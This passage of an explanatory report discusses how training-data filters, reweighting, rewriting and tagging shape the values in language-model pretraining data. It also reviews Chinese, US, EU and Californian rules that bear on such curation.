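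Dodge and colleagues also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The first two rates are uncertain. The dialect model assigned only 0.07% of the finished dataset to African American English, so a few mislabelled pages with slang or swearing could make up much of that group. But other evidence suggests the blocklist removed too much. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

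A trained toxicity classifier can have the same problem if its labels are biased. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times higher for the most strongly detoxified model.

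Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Annotators often mistake African American English for toxic language, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. The figures above come from methods that steer a model's output, so they don't measure the damage a data filter would do. But a filter trained on the same labels would tend to remove text that uses the dialect or names those groups.

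### What quality filters favour

Developers also remove text that they consider poor quality, usually without thinking of this as a decision about values. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which favoured web pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. When run on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, the filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

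Each of these effects was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. School and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation. Topic had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so a stricter quality filter could also increase the share of political text. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so it did not favour accuracy.

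The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still cites this study for the bias towards wealthy, educated and urban areas, so newer measurements of that bias seem to be scarce. There is newer evidence about language in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which reports that quality classifiers adapted from English ones did as well as native multilingual ones, without a bias towards English. However, their scores shifted for languages outside their training data, so a single cut-off could keep very different shares of the documents in each language.

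### Filters tested on a 2024 web crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven published filters on pages from an August 2024 crawl. They identified the people named on those pages and, for each filter, measured how much of the text mentioning each group it removed. In the table, "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

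| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with WebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the quality filters affected men more and removed far more text. If mentions fell by the percentages in the table, the WebText filter would raise women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%, while the word list would lower it only to 21.2%. An auditor who tested only the word list could therefore wrongly conclude that the pipeline as a whole lowers women's share.

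A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3% of those mentioning men. Because the study compared only sentences that some filter had flagged, these figures don't measure how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

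Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that the filters flagged. That percentage is not the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students' reasons are more useful to an auditor. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, such as how to examine a wart, and 54 for their political viewpoints, such as an accusation that the Democrats were letting in foreigners to gain voters.

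More detailed labels don't fully stop classifiers from mistaking pages about harm for harmful pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that separates toxic pages from pages that only discuss a harmful topic, but most of its false positives were still pages reporting on harm.

Few developers describe any filtering by values. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering scripts or results, which prevents outsiders from repeating tests of the filters.

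### Changing how often a model sees a document

OpenAI corrected the balance of men and women without restoring the images it had removed. To explain the method, it imagines a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter that removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

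w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives "unfiltered" a probability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a very accurate one might only learn the filter's rule. After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the original data and "man" was 1% more frequent. The method restores the original balance, including any bias it had.

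Reweighting can also change the balance between viewpoints. Suppose that 40,000 of a million documents (4%) argue for closing homeless shelters, 10,000 (1%) argue for keeping them open, and the developer wants parity. The weight for each side is

weight = target share / current share

To keep the two sides at 5% of the dataset in total, each needs a share of 2.5%. The weights are 2.5/4 = 0.625 for closing and 2.5/1 = 2.5 for keeping open. The developer could also reach parity by changing only one side:

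| Approach | Weight for closing | Weight for keeping open | Final share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the smaller side | 1 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Keep the total at 5% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Cut the larger side | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0% |

With a total of 5%, the model trains once on each of the 25,000 documents in favour of closing shelters, and an average of 2.5 times on each of the 10,000 in favour of keeping them open. The two sides take up equal space, but the second has far less variety. If a single campaign group wrote 3,000 of those 10,000 documents, the model trains on that group's documents 7,500 times in total and may learn its slogans better than the arguments. Signs of this include the model repeating whole phrases, or continuing to improve on the repeated documents but not on new ones with the same view.

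Labelling errors can also unbalance the data. Suppose 80% of the documents marked as arguing for closing shelters are marked correctly, but only 50% of those marked as arguing for keeping them open are. With the same weights, the model trains on 20,000 real arguments for closing shelters and 12,500 for keeping them open, not counting any that the judge missed. The developer should therefore check the labels before calculating the weights.

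Repetition grows quickly when a developer also filters strictly. In the experiments in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the model saw most text no more than twice. But for Arabic, keeping only the best 20% of the data meant repeating it five times, and keeping the best 10% meant repeating it ten times.

### Adding a value measurement to the choice of mixture

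Developers already use experiments to decide how often to sample each kind of text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, did this. The team began with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets. After removing duplicates and the answers to benchmark questions, they sorted the documents by 40 topics and five levels of quality, which gave 200 groups. They then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used the results to fit a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each group's weight in the mixture.

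In his summary of the pipeline, Held gives benchmark performance as the regression's target and mentions no measurement of values. Snorkel AI presented a similar study that used 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and question answering. Choosing a mixture this way can still unintentionally change its normative content. If the regression favoured a source like the advice forum in the earlier example, repeating its posts five times would more than double the prevalence of shaming in the training data.

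An auditor could detect this before the main training run by labelling a sample from each group. Sampling 100 documents per group would require 20,000 labels, which a judge could supply with human checks. The auditor could then estimate the prevalence in a proposed mixture by averaging the groups' prevalences, weighted by each group's share of the mixture. The developer could set a limit and choose the best-performing mixture that stays within it.

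The developer could also give the 1,000 small models a test of values and fit a second regression to the results. This would measure behaviour directly, but models this small may be unable to answer a dilemma sensibly, so the test might instead compare the probabilities they assign to two prepared answers. An effect found in the small models could change in a larger model or after post-training.

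Value criteria could also go into the instructions for selecting text. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a language model that follows a written specification to turn each web page into training text or discard it. It produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the pipeline behind DCLM, another web dataset, did from the same pages. A developer could add a sentence to the specification on how to treat pages that shame poor people. But to process 17.1 trillion tokens, the project used smaller models that imitate the language model and agree with 94.6% of its filtering decisions. If only 1% of pages shame poor people, the smaller models could misjudge all of them and still have that rate of agreement.

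### Adding documents

Adding documents keeps the whole original dataset, and targeted examples have reduced misaligned choices more than filtering has. In the shelter example, the developer could also write 15,000 new documents in favour of keeping shelters open instead of repeating the existing 10,000. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that a small set of human social media comments plus generated ones gave results close to those from the full human set.

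The new text may also carry the opinions and habits of the model that wrote it. Using several models to write it reduces the risk that one model's habits dominate. If the trained model gives the intended answer only when a question resembles the added documents, it has learned too narrow a lesson. To check for this, the developer needs test questions from someone who hasn't seen the documents.

### Tagging and rewriting

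Tagging a document lets a model learn from it while also learning that it belongs to a separate category. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that are unlikely to lead to the tag. Tagging and the study's other measures together reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%.

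Tagging keeps information that removal would lose, but part of the protection comes from a search procedure that anyone with a copy of the model's weights can leave out. The classifier can also miss documents. If it tags 80% of the comments that approve of shaming poor people, the model trains on the other 20% as ordinary text. A developer can test for this by checking how often the model expresses the attitude when neither the prompt nor the search uses the tag.

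Rewriting is meant to keep a document's facts while changing its attitude. Maini and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, using 12 prompts for formats ranging from podcasts to lectures. They asked for every sentence to be safe even when read alone, which can make the result vague. In one example, the original caption of a lynching postcard includes the place, the year and the fact that such cards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation that opens with a picture "from a long time ago" and mentions trees, which are not in the caption.

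Rewriting also replaces many writers' voices with one model's voice. If a developer rewrote the shelter comment and thousands like it as lessons in kindness, a model trained on the results might learn to lecture people who only asked about the council's decision. It might also fail to recognise the original attitude when a real neighbour expresses it. An auditor should compare a sample of rewritten documents with the originals, looking for lost facts, new errors and added moralising.

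### A checklist for auditing the data again

1. Draw a new random sample from the changed dataset and have people label it without knowing which version it came from. Don't rely on the classifier that chose what to remove. In the example of 1,000 comments, it would report that no cases were left, although 10 remained.
2. Sample the removed documents as well, and count how many the codebook would have kept. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a dataset excludes as well as what it contains.
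3. Compare removal rates by source, topic, dialect and the groups mentioned, after the whole pipeline has run. *AboutMe* (2024) offers a way to study website owners, using the descriptions on their "about" pages. It examines whose pages survive when a filter keeps only the highest scores and whose disappear when it removes only the lowest.
4. Recalculate prevalence by document, by token and by exposure for every label in the value scheme, including those that nobody meant to change.
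5. List the most repeated documents, and count how many different writers or sources stand behind each view.
6. Train trial models on the original data, the changed data, and a version with the same number of documents removed at random. Test them before and after post-training, on the target trait, general ability and text from the groups most affected.
7. Record the reason for each change. The software that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CuratorKIT*, describe does this for every example it rejects. Maini and colleagues suggest publishing a safety report card with each dataset, and a developer could add the prevalence of each value before and after curation.

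## Who decides which values are acceptable

Before a developer removes, adds or reweights training data, someone has to decide which values are a problem. Developers usually decide this in private. China's government, by contrast, has published its criteria as a national standard with numerical limits on training data, which makes it the clearest case.

### China's limits on training data

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the safety of generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some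 of the companies that have to follow the standard helped to write it.

A developer who follows it takes four steps:

1. Sample each source at random before collecting from it. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of its content is prohibited, leave the whole source out.
2. After collection, sample the data from each source again and apply the same limit.
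3. Filter all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human checks.
4. Check the result. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The first three steps are in the main text, and the fourth is in an appendix marked "for reference". The appendix also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

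The standard's term for prohibited content is "illegal and unhealthy information", and another appendix lists 29 kinds of it. The list opens with inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and "harming the national image" comes soon after. It also includes discrimination by gender, age, health and other traits, and violations of privacy. An annotator using this list could well reject the shelter comment because the neighbours posted pictures of people without permission. But the annotator might also reject an accurate report that a city had closed its shelters in winter, if they thought it made the country look bad.

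A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET's translation of the draft, notes that the draft counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

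The human check uses a large enough sample to be precise. If 4% of a dataset is prohibited, a random sample of 4,000 items has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With a 4% limit, a dataset with 3.4% prohibited content would pass about 98% of the time, and one with 4.6% would pass about 4% of the time. These figures account only for sampling error. If a lenient annotator would reject 3% of the items and a strict one 6%, the dataset would pass or fail depending on who reviewed it.

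The software check is weaker. A classifier with a false-positive rate above 2% would fail a dataset that contained nothing prohibited. A developer could avoid this by checking the data with the same classifier that filtered it, but then the dataset would pass almost automatically, because the classifier would miss the same documents twice.

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies are in "cutthroat competition" and release new models quickly. However, officials can use the standard when companies register their services, and can ask for the results then.

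### American rules for government purchases

The best-known American rule on the values of AI models applies only to federal purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, limits agencies to buying language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

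Both principles concern outputs. The order does not limit the views in the training data or require an audit of them. It also tells officials to let vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt or test results.

The word "intentionally" matters to an auditor because it makes the order put more pressure on developers who adjust their data than on those who never examine it. Suppose a web crawl contains four documents in favour of closing shelters for every one against. A developer who trains on it unchanged probably hasn't intentionally encoded a judgment. A developer who reweights the documents so that both sides count equally has made a deliberate change that an opponent could call an ideological judgment. The order doesn't address a developer who audits the data, finds the imbalance and leaves it unchanged.

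The order also names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under it. An auditor who used that list as a value scheme would find only one side's ideas. The White House budget office (OMB) later issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats the two principles without naming an ideology.

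Under this guidance, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, the system or the data. A summary of the model is enough, so a vendor may provide nothing specifically about the data. Agencies can also ask about pretraining and post-training, tests for political bias, and changes made to comply with another government's rules. If an agency asked about such changes, a developer who had filtered a dataset to meet the Chinese standard would have to disclose the filtering. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. One objection, made in Lawfare, is that OMB hasn't explained how a language model should determine whether an analysis is accurate.

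Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others criticised a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, and objected to its phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend their use at any time.

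That clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A Pentagon memo dated the next day kept the original principles, stated that compliance was mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vendor selling the same model to both agencies may have to meet two different descriptions of acceptable conduct, and neither specifies what the training data should contain.

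### The case against curators, and the reply

Critics of curation worry that a few people will write their own views into models that millions use. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI researchers acknowledging that their method matched GPT-3 to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". One team's decisions can also affect many models. According to Obi and colleagues, people had downloaded Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference data more than 109,000 times by 2024 and used it in over 156 models.

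Well-intentioned choices about values can still have bad results. Trump's order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. The order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Filters meant to remove abuse have also removed a lot of inoffensive writing by and about minorities.

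Defenders of curation reply that uncurated data already favour some views. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) cites research on web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training.

The crawlers' rules for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. The companies that run the crawlers don't publish those rules. Quality filters then add further biases, and a trained model can be more biased than its data.

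The shelter example shows how hard it is to find a neutral default. Suppose 80% of the relevant documents are in favour of closing shelters, but 55% of surveyed residents are. A developer could keep the 80%, match the 55%, aim for 50%, or train the model to explain both cases without taking a side. The developer would need a reason for any of these choices. Keeping the 80%, for example, gives the most weight to the people who write the most online.

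This reply rebuts the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular curator's choices. The web's slant at least comes from many writers with different interests, while a company or government can change a dataset to suit itself. But a deliberate change has the advantage that someone can explain and reverse it.

Some changes are easier to justify than others. Supporters and opponents of the shelter could both accept removing posts that urge people to photograph the queue, but many opponents would object if a developer cut the number of documents on their side. In political philosophy, "public reason" is the idea that people with power over others should give reasons that those others could accept. It's a useful test for a curator, although people disagree about what others could reasonably accept.

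### From "rare in the data" to "should be added"

An audit can show that a value is rare, but concluding that a developer should add more of it takes further argument. *Value Imprint* found that justice was the rarest of its seven values, at about 3% of the labelled items. Obi and colleagues call the scarcity of such values a "cause for concern" because they matter in social and legal systems. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Ike Obi goes further, hoping that companies will build "more balanced datasets" that better reflect the values of the communities they serve.

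Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Few items in the dataset concern justice.
2. A model trained on it will therefore handle questions of justice badly.
3. The model's users need it to handle them well.
4. Adding examples would fix this without doing more harm elsewhere.

The audit supports only the first statement. On the second, Obi and colleagues concede that an imbalance may not make a model perform badly, depending on its use. They argue that the main problem is a lack of variety, since a handful of examples can't cover the many situations in which justice matters. This is convincing for WebGPT, where the classifier found roughly eight answers about justice, but less so for hh-rlhf, where 1.76% of 338,704 texts is about 6,000. Eighty well-chosen answers were enough to change GPT-3's behaviour on sensitive subjects, so a small share of the data doesn't prove that a model will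 learn too little.

The third statement is a value judgment, and rarity can't justify it. Documents defending slavery are also rare, and nobody concludes that developers should add them. The justification has to come from what the model is for. Obi and colleagues' best argument is that a medical model should be able to reason about medical ethics as well as provide medical information. They propose minimum standards for each field before anyone deploys a model. It would make more sense to apply such standards to the model's answers than to the share of ethical text in its training data, because the answers may not reflect that share.

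Balance is also a poor target, because it depends on how the auditor divides up the values. With seven categories, an equal share is 14.3%, so justice's share would have to more than quadruple. If the auditor merged the two information categories, an equal share would be 16.7%. Splitting justice into human rights and animal rights would give it two shares. Balance can also conflict with reflecting a community's values, since few communities care about seven things equally, though *Value Imprint* didn't survey any community to check this.

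A sound recommendation to add training data would start from a failure in the model's behavior. Suppose a council uses a model to advise people who have lost their housing, and in 40% of test cases the model doesn't mention their right to appeal. If adding examples to the training data reduces that to 5% in a trial, the council has a good reason to add them, whatever share of the original dataset concerned justice.

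### Research that leaves "values" undefined

Researchers who try to give models human values often don't define those values. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% didn't name the group whose values a model should follow.

Treating people's preferences as their values is a problem because someone may prefer an answer for being shorter or more confident, which reveals little about their values. Smart and colleagues also object to leaving people out altogether. Some of the papers used language models to write the answers, choose between them and evaluate the result. An audit that uses a language model to judge synthetic data also risks leaving people out.

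The percentages are less certain than they look. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers that involve learning from human preferences, so their sample was likely to contain many papers that rely on preferences. The readers also disagreed a good deal. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but its 15 agreement figures average about 70%. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25, too low for even tentative conclusions.

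Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard to reduce to simple answers, and they reject the assumption that readers are interchangeable. Their general finding is still plausible, since most of the papers would lack a definition even with an error of 10 points either way. They recommend that researchers examine the prompts and answers in preference datasets, which is one form of value audit. To avoid the fault they describe, an auditor should define each value and state whose judgment of it the audit uses.

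### Ways to limit a curator's discretion

One safeguard is to label the same sample with several value schemes, since each picks out different parts of a text like the shelter comment. If a dataset looks lopsided under only one scheme, the auditor should suspect that the scheme is causing the imbalance. But several schemes can miss the same values, and none of them determines what the developer should do with the findings.

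Public input can help decide which values are acceptable, depending on who takes part. The GSA's clause changed after two rounds of comments, including more than 75 over the summer, but technology companies were prominent among the commenters. Open consultations favour organisations that can pay someone to read a draft. A large enough random sample of the public avoids this problem. Smart and colleagues report that most papers that gave the number of raters used fewer than 100. Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided question, compared with about 3 points for 1,000.

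A representative sample can still leave out the people most affected. If one person in 500 is homeless, a panel of 1,000 would include about two. The developer could recruit more homeless people, as an auditor oversamples a small source, and report their answers separately. A majority vote shouldn't be the only test, because a majority might approve of photographing the queue.

Publishing the codebook lets outsiders relabel a sample and see whether they get the same result. China's list of risks has political content, but developers can at least see from it what officials object to. Vendors know less about what the GSA will test for, because it has the right to test for any factor it chooses. But a published codebook also helps people get unwanted text past a filter, so a developer might publish the definitions and examples and keep the exact keywords private.

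Existing rules offer few ways to appeal. The Chinese standard requires services to accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them, and OMB requires a channel for reporting bad outputs. Neither provides a specific procedure for appealing a website's exclusion from training. Under the 5% rule, a developer could exclude all of a local newspaper's reporting because 6% of the site's content, mostly readers' comments, was prohibited. An appeal would require the developer to tell the newspaper about the exclusion, have different people label a new sample, and restore the source if the first result was wrong. Appeals would usually come too late for the current model, but they could correct the data for the next one. Publishing the number of successful appeals would show how often the original filter makes mistakes.

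### Disclosure laws and the reasons for choices

People can only challenge choices they know about. The European Union and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the EU's form, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Large developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content came from each. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

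Early compliance with the requirement to publish summaries of training content was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. In March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) counted four providers that had published summaries, all with small or open-source models. These counts may understate current compliance, because enforcement began in August 2026 and models already on the market have until August 2027.

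California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve subjects, including how developers acquired, cleaned and filtered the data. Orr finds the early statements vague. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The statements from Google and Mistral quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* are much the same, so an auditor could hardly tell the three companies' datasets apart.

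Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list would show what a dataset contains but not why. Developers make many small decisions as they go, and the documentation later presents them as a tidy plan, which hides where they could have chosen differently. Orr argues that outsiders can't contest these choices without knowing the reasons for them.

The shelter example supports this objection. Suppose a developer scrapes a local news site, deletes comments that contain certain words, and repeats posts from an advice forum five times. The EU summary would name the news site only if it was among the largest sources. It wouldn't show the repetition, because the form doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and the Commission deliberately kept exactly how developers curate data confidential. California's summary should mention the filtering, but a sentence or two might be enough. Neither law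 requires the developer to publish the codebook, how common any view is in the data, or the reason for repeating the forum posts.

The laws therefore reveal less about what the data contains than Orr's contrast between "what" and "why" might suggest. In the earlier example, repeating the forum's posts more than doubled the share of training documents that shamed poor people, but a list of domains would have looked the same with or without the repetition. Outsiders can still sometimes find harm without knowing the developer's reasons. Dodge and colleagues compared C4's data with and without its blocklist and showed how much harmless text the blocklist had removed. But anyone who wants to argue that the developer should have chosen differently needs to know its reasons.

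A developer could meet Orr's objection by writing a short record when making each decision, before anyone knows how the model will turn out:

After consulting a public panel, the data team decided to give documents for and against closing shelters equal weight, because users will ask about both sides and the model should explain each one well. The team also considered leaving the data alone or matching a survey of residents. Two panel members disagreed with the decision, and their reasons are attached. The team should reverse the decision if a trial model explains either side worse than the control does.

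A critic could dispute the reason, propose another alternative or run the trial. A developer could still write a misleading record, but writing the record in advance would make it harder to invent a justification later.

Requiring such records by law could be difficult in the United States. The company xAI has challenged California's law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. LawAI expects the appeal to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. A law requiring companies to explain their value judgments might be harder to defend in court than one requiring a list of sources, because it would compel them to discuss their opinions.

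Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare data transparency laws to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They warn that a disclosure may lack the information its readers need, that the rules may go unenforced, and that disclosure may change nothing. For a value audit, a regulator could address the first problem by giving independent auditors confidential access to a random sample of the data and to figures on how often each source appears in training. A few thousand documents would be enough to estimate the prevalence of all but rare views, and the developer wouldn't have to publish the dataset.
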